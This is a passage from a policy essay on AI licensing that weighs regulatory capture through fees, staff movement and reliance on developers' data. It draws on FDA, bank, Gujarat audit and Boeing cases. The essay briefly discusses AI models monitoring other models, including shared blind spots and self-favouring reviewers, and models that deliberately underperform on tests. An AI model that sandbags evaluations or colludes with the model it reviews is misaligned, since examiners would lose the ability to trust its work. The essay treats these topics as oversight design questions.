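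von Knebel, in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, warns that borrowing expertise without building any inside the agency may make a regulator more dependent over time, much as the NRC would be if its last fuel specialist retired.

### AI tools as reviewers

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, leave far more evidence than people can read. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate them, told the Associated Press that checking only the final result can hide serious mistakes. An agent may book the right flight, for example, but do something harmful along the way, so an examiner has to look at every step.

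The ten attempts at The Last Ones could use a billion tokens, or about 750 million words. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take 50,000 hours. That is a year's work for 34 people, at the NRC's figure of 1,481 productive hours per person per year. Much of the text would be earlier work that the model was re-reading, but even a twentieth of it would take one person more than a year and a half to read. A regulator therefore needs software to pick out the passages worth reading, and the best software for this is another AI model.

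The most capable AI tool available for reviewing a model may be that model itself, or an earlier one from the same developer. Related models may share weaknesses, so the tool may miss mistakes that it would also make. It might also favour its own work. If the tool runs on the developer's servers, the developer could learn what the examiners are looking for, or change the tool during a review.

A rival's model would be less likely to have the same blind spots as the model under review, but sending it the records would reveal the developer's secrets to a competitor. The regulator could instead run an openly available model on government computers. That would keep the records private, though the model may be weaker than the one it is checking.

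The regulator can measure how well any tool works by planting known faults in the records and counting how many the tool finds. If staff plant 50 faults and the tool finds 45, it misses one in ten. Adding a second tool that also misses one in ten, but for unrelated reasons, would reduce the share missed by both to one in 100. If both tools missed the same faults, that share would stay at one in ten. Two models from one developer may miss the same faults, so they are a poor substitute for two independent examiners. Planted faults test only for the kinds of fault that staff thought of, so people should still read a random sample of the passages that the tools passed as harmless.

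Public bodies are beginning to depend on developers for such tools. HM Treasury said OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for their models, while the government is spending £100 million on the lab. The lab will look for biological threats and will not regulate AI companies, so the gift is less troubling than it would be for a licensing agency. An agency that could not afford to examine a model without free credits from its developer would find it hard to refuse that model a licence.

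### Can government keep up?

A regulator needs a few people as good as the researchers who build the most advanced models, who are usually the people skeptics have in mind when they say government can never keep up. They would look for ways to draw out abilities that ordinary tests miss, judge whether a model is deliberately underperforming, and assess a developer's claim that a new training method has made its model safe. Without them, a regulator could run all its planned tests and still miss a danger that nobody had thought to test for.

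Most of the other work needs different skills. Penetration testers, who break into computer systems to find their weaknesses, can design a realistic network for a model to attack. Software engineers can run the attempts, and statisticians can decide how many are enough. Auditors can check that a developer follows its own safety rules and that the model it releases is the one it submitted, for instance by comparing digital fingerprints of the two files. Lawyers can write licence conditions that secure access and say when a new version needs a new test. In its July advertisement, AISI sought a strong software engineer for this sort of work, to build secure systems for the institute's researchers, and did not require a career in security.

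AISI's record partly supports both sides. A public body of modest size ran a demanding test of a leading model and found vulnerabilities that developers listed in their safety documents. But by May 2026 a single model had completed both of AISI's simulated networks and all six of its longest tasks. AISI says it is building new networks and adding active defences. That work mostly needs engineers and security specialists, so more money could speed it up, but the new tests may not stay difficult for long.

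Unlike AISI, a licensing agency whose tests had become too easy could refuse a licence until the developer supplied a harder test and gave the agency's staff enough access to repeat it. The developer would then pay for much of the work of keeping the tests hard enough, and would have a reason to do it quickly. The agency would still need specialists who could judge whether a test was really hard.

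## Whether being paid by licensees biases a regulator

A regulator that tests models with developers' money may become reluctant to refuse those developers a licence. The argument that such payments cause capture has four steps:

1. The agency depends on its licensees' money.
2. Licensees can withhold that money, or credibly threaten to.
3. Officials protect the money by treating licensees leniently.
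4. Fee funding therefore causes capture.

The NRC depends heavily on fees, but no single licensee has much power to threaten its funding. The fees are compulsory, and Congress sets the agency's budget. A company with 20 reactors would pay about $118 million in annual fees, or 12 percent of that budget, but it could avoid them only by closing its plants, and it would lose far more than the NRC by doing so.

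Companies have more leverage over a regulator if they can take their fees to another one. They also gain leverage as a group if the fee law expires every few years and the agency needs their support to renew it. Even then, officials may not give in, because they don't keep the fees themselves and a disaster could ruin the agency's reputation.

### What would prove capture

Stigler argues in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* that industries obtain favourable regulation from politicians by offering votes and campaign resources. A few firms with a lot at stake will organise to get it, while each consumer loses too little to fight it. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. The limits tended to be more generous where many farmers owned trucks, and where railways carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

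Fees paid to the regulator play no part in this theory, because the industry exerts its influence through elected politicians, who also control the budgets of tax-funded agencies.

Under the stricter test in Carpenter and Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, anyone alleging capture must show what the public interest required and that the industry deliberately and successfully moved policy away from it. Showing that an agency collects fees does not establish either point.

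As von Knebel explains, Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which makes regulation less useful but still worth having. A drug regulator that hurried some reviews to please the industry might be weakly captured and still keep many dangerous medicines off the market.

### Drug companies bargain over what their fees buy

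Before 1992, the FDA had no deadlines for reviewing new drugs, and both companies and patients complained about the wait. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay et al., 2012) describes the 1992 Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) as a bargain between the agency, Congress and interest groups. Companies would pay fees, and the FDA would use them to hire more reviewers and decide faster. The FDA now aims to complete 90 percent of standard reviews within 10 months and 90 percent of priority reviews within six months. Priority reviews are for drugs that promise a significant improvement on existing treatments.

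A drug company pays the FDA more than $4 million to submit an application that contains clinical data. It pays when it applies and owes the same amount whether or not the FDA approves the drug, so it can't punish the agency for a rejection by withholding the fee. It also can't take the application to another American regulator.

The companies are in a stronger position as a group than individually. Every five years, before Congress renews the fee law, the FDA negotiates with their trade associations over the fees and the agency's performance goals. The government sends the agreed goals to Congress in a letter before the new law is passed. The current law expires in September 2027, and if Congress let it lapse, the FDA would lose the money that pays many of its reviewers. According to the AI Now Institute, the agency also reports to the companies on how it spent their fees and whether it met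 its deadlines, and holds meetings with them far more often than with the public.

The FDA has become more dependent on industry fees. Fees paid for about half of the $680 million it expected to spend on new drug reviews in 2008, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. By the agency's own figures for fiscal 2024, fees from all the industries it regulates supplied a little under half of its total budget and about two-thirds of its spending on human drugs. The AI Now Institute cites an estimate of 65 percent for the whole agency, but that is closer to the share for human drugs.

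The limits on how the FDA could spend the fees show the companies' bargaining power most clearly. For the first ten years, the FDA could use the fees to review a drug but not for much of the work of monitoring its safety once patients were taking it. The 2002 renewal relaxed this rule. GAO reported that year that the FDA expected to spend about $71 million in fees over five years on managing the risks of newly approved drugs, enough for 100 new employees. The earlier restriction made sense for companies that were paying for faster decisions, but a regulator free to choose how to spend the fees would probably have put some of them into safety monitoring sooner.

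Faster reviews also helped patients. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Organised patient groups had campaigned for faster reviews, so the change in policy alone does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, which would require evidence that the FDA became faster by becoming careless.

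### Are drugs approved just before a deadline less safe?

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, looked for such evidence in the timing of approvals. They compared drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. If reviewers were rushing, the first group should have had more safety problems later. They counted a drug as having a serious safety problem if it left the market for safety reasons or received a new "black box" warning, the strongest the FDA puts on a label.

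The FDA disputed the results at once. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, the agency could not reproduce the study's numbers. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings but said the FDA's own records had also missed some. He published revised figures in July 2008.

| Share of drugs with a serious safety problem | Approved just before a deadline | Approved at other times |
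|---|---|---|
| Original study, March 2008 | 14% | 3% |
| Revised figures, July 2008 | 15% (of 88 drugs) | 5% (of 226 drugs) |

After the correction, the first group's rate was about three times the second's, down from more than four times. The revised percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, and chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 1 percent of the time. But the result depends on very few drugs. If four of the 13 belonged in the other group, the rates would be about 11 and 7 percent, and chance could easily explain that gap.

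The two sides also seem to have disagreed about which drugs belonged in which group. Douglas Throckmorton, then deputy director of the FDA's drug centre, said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before a deadline. In the revised figures, only 28 percent were approved in that period. Repeat reviews may account for some of the difference. When the FDA sends an application back and the company resubmits it, a new deadline applies, so a drug can be late by the original deadline and on time by the new one. Only 37 percent of the standard applications the FDA approved in 2001 had succeeded at the first review.

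In their 2012 article, Carpenter and colleagues extended the work, first showing that the deadlines affected the timing of the FDA's decisions. Among priority drugs still under review, the approval rate in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, was about eight times the rate in the fourth. By the eighth month it had dropped nearly twelvefold from its peak. Standard drugs showed a similar peak in the twelfth month, which moved to the tenth after the FDA adopted the shorter deadline in 1997. That move is hard to explain by anything other than the deadline.

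They then compared the later safety records of 337 drugs that the FDA had approved between 1993 and 2007, allowing for the disease each drug treated, its novelty and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. (The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, which for rare events is close to the chance itself.) They suggest that reviewers facing a deadline may have less time to settle label wording and risk-management plans.

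Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli dispute this second finding in a comment, *Time Enough for Safety*. They argue that the 2012 dataset contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. With corrected data and additional controls, they found no robust or statistically significant link between deadlines and safety problems. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so the agency had an interest in the answer, but Carpenter had his own earlier finding to defend. It is well established that approvals bunch before deadlines, but it remains uncertain whether those drugs are less safe.

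### Deadlines can cause trouble without fees

Even if the rushed approvals were less safe, the fees might not be the cause. Under PDUFA, missing too many deadlines could put tens of millions of dollars in fees at risk, so the fees added to the pressure to meet them. But Congress could also impose deadlines on an agency funded entirely by taxes, or charge companies fees without promising a quick decision.

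Regulators seem to rush some approvals even without a formal deadline. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examines drug approvals in the United States, Europe and East Asia. December accounted for 15 percent of approvals in the United States and 21 percent in the other countries, compared with the roughly 8 percent expected if approvals were spread evenly through the year. Approvals also rose at the ends of months and before national holidays, including Thanksgiving in the United States and the Lunar New Year in Asia.

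In the United States and the European Union, which had the necessary data, drugs approved in these busy periods later had more reports of harm. None of the regulators had a formal yearly quota, and the FDA's financial year ends in September, not December. Cohen and colleagues think reviewers simply want to finish pending work. They found no sign that companies timed their applications to benefit or that the December drugs were harder to assess.

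This suggests that officials can rush for reasons other than protecting fee income. It doesn't rule out an effect of fees, because several of the regulators in the study also charge drug companies, and Cohen and colleagues did not compare fee-funded agencies with tax-funded ones. The results are more useful as a warning about deadlines, including those the NRC is preparing to adopt.

### Did withdrawals rise after the FDA began charging fees?

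Another approach is to compare drugs the FDA approved before and after the 1992 act. Between 1985 and 1992, it approved 193 drugs with new active ingredients, and six of them, or 3.1 percent, later left the market for safety reasons. Between 1993 and 2000, it approved 259, of which nine, or 3.5 percent, were later withdrawn for safety reasons. The FDA told GAO that this was not a real increase. GAO maintained that it was, but one fewer withdrawal in the later period would have made the two rates almost identical.

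Shorter periods give a more erratic picture:

| Year the FDA approved the drug | Share later withdrawn for safety |
|---|---|
| 1985–1988 | 4.39% |
| 1989–1992 | 1.96% |
| 1993–1996 | 1.56% |
| 1997–2000 | 5.34% |

Withdrawals are too rare to support firm conclusions about how fees or the shorter deadlines of 1997 affected drug safety. Comparing the four years on either side of the act would suggest that fees made drugs slightly safer, while the last two rows alone would suggest that the shorter deadlines made them much more dangerous.

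Other studies also disagree. *Industry funding of the FDA* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2005) found that the proportion of new drugs withdrawn was about the same before and after the act. A later *Health Affairs* study of 748 drugs approved from 1975 to 2009 found more safety warnings and withdrawals after the act, according to Clinical Research News' *PDUFA and the Increase in Drug Withdrawals* (2014). The later study allowed more years for problems to appear and counted warnings as well as withdrawals.

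No before-and-after comparison can isolate the effect of fees, because too much else changed. The FDA's drug review staff grew by 84 percent between 1992 and 2000, which should have made reviews more thorough as well as faster. American patients also increasingly received new drugs first. A rare side effect that once might have appeared in Europe and stopped an American approval would now appear after the FDA had approved the drug. Withdrawal rates could therefore rise even if reviewers were as careful as before.

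von Knebel writes that the FDA's financial dependence on companies has gone together with faster approvals and more safety withdrawals. The evidence for faster approvals is strong. The evidence on withdrawals is too mixed to support the claim.

### A bank that was its regulator's largest payer

Banking offers a clearer example of firms that could take their fees to another regulator. Until 2011, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) regulated savings banks in the United States. It received no appropriation from Congress and relied on the fees it charged those banks. Unlike a reactor operator, a savings bank could move to a different regulator by changing its charter, the licence under which it operated, and the OTS would then lose that bank's fees.

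Washington Mutual was the agency's largest bank and supplied between 12 and 15 percent of its revenue. The company with 20 reactors would pay about the same share of the NRC's revenue, but Washington Mutual could have left its regulator without closing its business. The bank made many risky home loans and failed in September 2008. It had about $307 billion in assets, and its failure was the largest of any bank in American history.

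*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), the report of a US Senate investigation, found that OTS examiners had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank in the five years before it failed, but their superiors rarely forced the bank to correct them. Those superiors also resisted the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, when it wanted to give the bank a worse rating. In an email, the director of the OTS described the bank's chief executive as "my largest constituent".

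Other savings banks had shown that they could choose their regulator. Countrywide, one of the largest mortgage lenders, moved from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) in March 2007. The move brought the OTS more fee income and gave it a reason to make itself attractive to other banks considering a switch.

The fees probably contributed to the OTS's leniency, but there were other possible causes. The agency's leaders also believed in lighter regulation. In 2003, a previous director posed for photographers with a chainsaw over a stack of rules to advertise the government's campaign against red tape. A director with those views might have been lenient with Washington Mutual even if taxpayers had funded his agency. Rising house prices also made the bank's loans look safer than they were, and regulators with other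 sources of funding missed similar problems.

Congress abolished the OTS after the crisis and gave most of its work on savings banks to the OCC, which is also funded by fees from the banks it supervises. Congress therefore kept fee funding but left banks with one fewer regulator to choose from. Banks can still choose between a national charter and a state one.

### State and federal examiners at the same banks

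*Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, studied American banks with state charters. A state agency and a federal one, either the FDIC or the Federal Reserve, took turns examining many of these banks on a fixed schedule. Both used the same rating scale, from 1 for the soundest banks to 5 for those most likely to fail. Banks did not choose which agency examined them next, so differences between banks could not explain why one set of examiners was stricter.

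Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners raised ratings more often, which undid some of the federal downgrades. Banks also reported more bad loans and lower profits under federal examiners, which suggests that stricter examiners made them more candid. In states where state examiners were particularly lenient compared with federal ones, more banks failed, and fewer repaid the money the government had lent them during the financial crisis.

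State agencies generally charge the banks they supervise, while the FDIC and the Federal Reserve did not charge these banks for examinations. A bank unhappy with its state agency could switch to a national charter and pay fees to the OCC instead. The pattern is therefore what we would expect if fees biased regulators.

However, state and federal agencies also differ in other ways. Agarwal and colleagues found that state examiners gave more weight to the local economy, perhaps because a strict rating could make a bank cut its lending to local businesses. Differences in the agencies' resources also explained some of the gap. The researchers found no support for the idea that state examiners were acting out of self-interest, for instance because they hoped for jobs at the banks. The study is strong evidence that two regulators can apply the same rules very differently, but it does not show that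 fees were the reason.

### Changing who pays the auditor in Gujarat

The best evidence that payment can corrupt an examiner comes from a randomised experiment with private auditors. The Indian state of Gujarat required its most polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution and reported the results to the state regulator. An auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the client.

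Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator for two years to test a different system. They took 473 factories and randomly put about half of them under new rules. For those factories:

- The regulator's scheme assigned an auditor at random, so the factory could not choose.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of doing the measurements properly.
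- Independent teams revisited a random sample of factories soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The other factories continued to hire their own auditors. The independent teams visited these factories too, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the chimney emissions.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, whereas independent teams found that 59 percent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a factory as complying when it was not. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully on the factories that had not hired them, so the difference did not come from assigning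 more honest auditors to the new system.

The factories under the new rules also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations across the pollutants measured. That is a modest improvement relative to how widely readings vary between factories. Much of it came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report.

The researchers introduced all these changes together, so they could not say how much each contributed. Random assignment may account for most of the effect, since an auditor had nothing to gain by pleasing a factory that could not hire him again. But the repeat measurements might have achieved much of the same result even if factories had kept choosing their auditors, because an auditor who lied would risk being caught. The higher flat fee may also have mattered, since an auditor who can't afford to take measurements may have to invent them.

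The experiment is therefore strong evidence against letting a firm privately choose and pay its own examiner with nobody checking, but weaker evidence against fees in general. A state could fund the central pool with a compulsory charge on factories, which would still pay for the audits but wouldn't control any auditor's income. Under Anthropic's draft AI bill, evaluators whom developers both chose and paid would be in much the same position as Gujarat's old auditors.

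### The 737 MAX and Boeing's own engineers

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The crashes are often cited as an example of the danger of fees, but they illustrate a different problem. Von Knebel writes that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had come to depend increasingly on fees from manufacturers, and that this dependence, together with Boeing's power to certify its own work, contributed to the disasters.

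The FAA gets most of its money from taxes on airline tickets, air cargo and aviation fuel, which go into a trust fund, and much of the rest from general taxation. It does not depend on manufacturers' fees, and for years Congress has used the agency's annual appropriation to stop it from introducing new user fees without specific permission. Boeing was not paying for the FAA's certification staff, so it could not have pressured the agency by threatening to stop.

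Boeing paid some of the people who checked its aircraft on the FAA's behalf. American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified people outside the agency. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, Boeing selected employees to judge whether parts of its designs met federal rules. Boeing also managed these employees' careers.

In both crashes, a new flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down after a faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. During development, Boeing had made the system more powerful and extended it to low-speed flight, but key FAA officials did not fully understand the change. A House committee's 2020 investigation, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, criticised Boeing's concealment of information and the FAA's oversight of the employees to whom it had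 delegated its authority. It found that some of those employees knew of problems and did not tell the agency.

An agency with no delegated examiners can still make a bad decision if a company hides important facts from it. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training airline pilots would need. That group consisted of government staff.

Congress responded in late 2020 by changing how the delegated employees are supervised. The FAA must now approve each person who does this work at a large manufacturer, and a company may face penalties if its managers pressure these employees. Changing the FAA's source of income would not have addressed the problem. Manufacturers' fees might even have helped if the FAA had used them to hire enough engineers to examine more of the design itself.

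### How politicians can weaken a tax-funded regulator

Delegation at the FAA also had support in Congress. Manufacturers argued that the agency was too slow, and a law signed in October 2018, just over three weeks before the first 737 MAX crash, encouraged the FAA to delegate more. The law came too late to affect the plane's certification, but it shows how an industry can influence a regulator's methods through the legislature without paying the regulator.

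Politicians can also leave a tax-funded agency short of money. From 1994 to 2001, Congress required the FDA to raise staff pay but did not fund about $250 million of the cost. The agency had to protect its spending on drug reviews, because the fee law barred it from collecting or using drug companies' fees if its tax-funded spending on those reviews fell below a set minimum. It couldn't measure that spending exactly until the end of the year, so it exceeded the minimum, by as much as 23 percent in 1996.

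The money for both the pay rises and the extra caution came from the FDA's other work. GAO found that the staff available for everything except drug and biologic reviews, including food safety and medical devices, fell from 7,736 full-time equivalents in 1992 to 6,571 in 2000. The FDA inspected fewer medical device makers and stopped routinely inspecting those that made lower-risk products. Fees were partly responsible, because they came with a rule that protected the drug programme at the expense of the rest. But device makers gained from fewer inspections without having to bargain over a fee, and the drug programme, which did depend on industry fees, grew.

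Even a well-funded agency may be unable to use its powers. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) licenses American gun dealers and is funded by taxes. Since the early 2000s, Congress, with the gun lobby's support, has barred the ATF, as a condition of its appropriation, from requiring dealers to count their stock every year. Supporters see this as protection for law-abiding businesses, but it also makes missing guns harder to find. Changing who funds the ATF would not remove the restriction.

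## Hiring from AI developers and relying on their information

An industry can influence a regulator without lobbying Congress or paying the regulator anything. Suppose a government examiner, whose whole salary comes from taxpayers, has to decide whether an AI model is safe enough to license. She used to work for the developer, still owns some of its shares and might like to go back in a few years, so she has several reasons to be lenient. Nearly everything she knows about the model also comes from documents the developer chose to send her.

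### Jobs, colleagues, shares and data

An official who hopes for a job in the industry may avoid upsetting companies that could hire her. A rule against recruiting from developers would not remove this incentive, because officials who have never worked for a developer can have the same hope. Limits on the jobs officials may take after leaving the regulator address it more directly.

Someone who has spent years at a developer may also share its outlook. She may assume, as her former colleagues do, that engineers will fix a known fault in the next version, and she may find their explanations more convincing than an outsider's. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture. Ethics rules rarely catch it, because she gains nothing from her leniency and believes she is right.

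A regulator's employee who owns shares in a developer has a direct financial interest in whether it gets a licence. If she owned $2 million of its stock and refusing the licence lowered the stock's value by 5 percent, she would lose $100,000. A stake in a former employer can also discourage criticism. Until 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit documents to take back equity that departing employees had already earned unless they promised not to disparage the company. OpenAI dropped those terms after journalists reported them, and said it had never taken back anyone's equity.

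Relying on the developer's data would affect even an examiner with no ties to the company. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who know they lack expertise seek it from large technology companies, which have an interest in the outcome. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of its test runs. The developer could easily send the examiner 50 runs without a failure. She would need a legal right to the full records to pick 300 runs at random, which would give her a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure.

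### What 17 interviews found

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked experts how industry influences AI policy in the United States. They held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Nobody they approached was working for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewees saw a list of possible channels of influence, could add to it, and said which mattered most.

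| Channel | Interviews | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering debate towards some problems and away from others |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings and dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding researchers or supplying their computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding information, or releasing only what helps the company |

A developer can set the agenda, for example by publishing its own safety policy first so that officials treat it as the starting point for regulation. According to one of the interviews, companies also argue that the United States must avoid regulating AI if it is to win a race with China.

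The experts disagreed about how much the revolving door, the movement of staff between government and industry, mattered for AI. Some did not yet consider it a major problem. Others expected it to grow once AI rules took effect, because the people who wrote the rules would be valuable to the companies that had to follow them.

Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise inside government, paying for auditors and academic research with money from outside the industry, and requiring companies to report information that officials can verify. To address the revolving door, they suggest higher government pay and ethics offices with AI expertise. Most of the experts doubted that disclosure rules would be enough on their own, and many thought no targeted remedy would do much about cultural capture.

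Interviews suit this subject because much of the lobbying happens in private. But the counts show how many experts thought a channel was important, not how much it changed policy. The list they saw may have prompted some answers, and the sample was not random. No general-purpose AI rules were in force in the United States, so the experts could not yet have seen them enforced. Most did not believe American AI policy had already been captured, and the majority worried more about weak regulation than about rules that protect large companies from competitors.

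### Does the prospect of an industry job soften officials?

Patent examiners provide some of the best evidence that the prospect of a job in industry can influence regulators' decisions. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) links decisions by examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office to their later jobs at law firms that apply for patents. Examiners granted roughly 13 to 18 percent more patents to the firms that later hired them. At those rates, an examiner who normally approved 70 applications in 100 would approve about 79 to 83 in 100 from a future employer.

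Examiners whom a firm later hired were also more generous to other firms that might have hired them, and the effect was strongest in years when firms were recruiting. This makes it less likely that firms simply hired examiners who already thought well of their applications. Other inventors later cited the resulting patents less often, which suggests that the extra approvals went to weaker inventions.

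By contrast, at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, lawyers who later left for private law firms had generally obtained tougher outcomes than those who stayed. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal, 2015) followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers across 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts. It measured toughness by how much of investors' losses the SEC recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant.

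One explanation is that an ambitious lawyer can impress future employers by winning difficult cases. But better lawyers probably both win more cases and receive more job offers, so the study does not prove that the prospect of a job made anyone work harder. The study also found some signs of leniency among lawyers who joined firms that defend clients against the SEC, particularly those based in Washington.

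Research on bank regulators gives some support to the more favourable view. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used a large sample of online CVs to trace moves between regulators and private employers. More staff left for the private sector when enforcement was intense. If banks mainly hired them to reward leniency, more should have left when enforcement was weak. Strict and complicated rules may instead make people who understand them more valuable to banks. The study compares flows of workers, so it can't show whether a particular examiner was lenient with a future employer.

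These results are compatible, because what impresses an employer depends on the job. An SEC lawyer's victories are public, and a defence firm wants someone who knows how to win. A patent examiner makes thousands of low-profile decisions, and the firms that benefit from generous ones may also be hiring. An AI examiner who published her tests under her own name would have more reason to show rigour than one who privately decided whether a developer's evidence was good enough and then applied to that developer for a job. The second examiner's incentives would be closer to the patent examiner's.

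### Supervising one bank all year

Large banks are too complicated for a regulator to understand from occasional visits. The Federal Reserve therefore assigns a permanent team to each of the largest, which is called continuous supervision. According to Eisenbach and colleagues' *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (2015), each of the eight most important bank groups had a team of 15 to 20 people in 2014. The team read the bank's daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, met its managers regularly and examined particular businesses in depth. Its members could ask an executive how he had become comfortable with a risky decision and compare his answer with what he had told them a year earlier.

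Over time, a bank's supervisors learn which managers give straight answers and which risks the usual reports leave out. Much of that knowledge depends on the bank's cooperation. Supervisors who need information from the bank every week may hesitate to fight it over one finding, and after several years they may see its staff more as colleagues than as people they are supposed to check.

In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervised several of the banks at the centre of the financial crisis, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. For his *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision*, he interviewed New York Fed staff, many of whom thought supervisors had deferred too much to the banks and had not pursued problems forcefully. They also described a culture in which people feared contradicting their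 superiors and the search for consensus weakened their findings. One person claimed to have seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

The interviews took place after the crisis, when it was clear which warnings had mattered, and they do not measure how much deference contributed to the crisis. But the New York Fed was investigating itself, so it had little reason to exaggerate the problem. Beim recommended hiring experts who would speak up and encouraging them to do so.

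Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in 2011 as an examiner at Goldman Sachs and secretly recorded many of her meetings. She said her superiors pressed her to soften a finding that the bank lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest, then fired her when she refused. The New York Fed denied this and said it fired her for poor performance. A judge threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds, without deciding who was right.

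Bank regulators use three main safeguards against this kind of deference:

- **Rotation** moves supervisors to another bank, commonly after about five years, before they grow too close to the first. In a team of 20 with five-year postings, four people arrive each year. If each needs a year to learn the bank, about four of the 20 are always learning. With two-year postings, it would be ten.
- **Second-team review** has people outside the dedicated team check its conclusions. They may examine the same risk at several banks at once, which shows whether one team has accepted an explanation that the others rejected.
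- **Cooling-off periods** delay a move to industry. Since 2005, senior examiners at the federal banking agencies have had to wait a year before working for a bank they recently oversaw.

A cooling-off period affects only examiners' hope of a job at the bank they supervise, not the deference that comes from familiarity, which rotation and outside review can reduce. A one-year period is also short compared with the rest of a career, and an examiner may be free to join a rival bank immediately.

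Replacing staff can also weaken supervision. In 2012 traders in JPMorgan Chase's investment office lost more than $6 billion. The Federal Reserve's inspector general later found that the New York Fed had identified risks in that office and planned to examine it, but never did. A reorganisation had caused heavy turnover in the team supervising the bank, and the team lost much of its earlier members' knowledge.

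### Moves between AI developers and government

Public AI institutes have recruited from developers since they began. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became research director of Britain's AISI, and Jade Leung joined it from OpenAI. Paul Christiano made a similar move to the American institute. People also move from government to developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. Later that year Rishi Sunak, who had founded AISI as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft. Britain's appointments watchdog told him not to lobby the government for them for two years after leaving office.

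These moves do not show that anyone acted improperly, and Irving and Christiano brought the skills the institutes lacked. But an examiner at either institute can see that a developer may be her next employer, and the pay gap makes that prospect attractive.

US criminal law bars federal employees from working on matters that would directly affect their own finances or their spouse's. An exemption covers holdings of up to $15,000 in publicly traded companies, but not stakes in private ones. An official who has to sell her shares can usually defer the capital gains tax by moving the money into government bonds or a diversified fund. The NRC goes further and bars many of its employees from owning shares in companies it regulates.

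Federal ethics rules also generally keep new officials out of cases involving an employer they left within the past year, unless their agency authorises them to take part. Former officials may never represent a company in a case they personally worked on, but they may usually take a job with that company. Senior bank examiners face a stricter rule, which bars them from taking such a job for a year.

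### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic compares these evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Unlike banks, which do not choose their examiners and cannot dismiss them, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators.

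Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the non-profit that measures AI time horizons. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but it may not reveal the redacted information.

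Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs the company's approval to publish its review. Anthropic plans an intermediate level of access at which evaluators could publish without approval but would see less than METR does.

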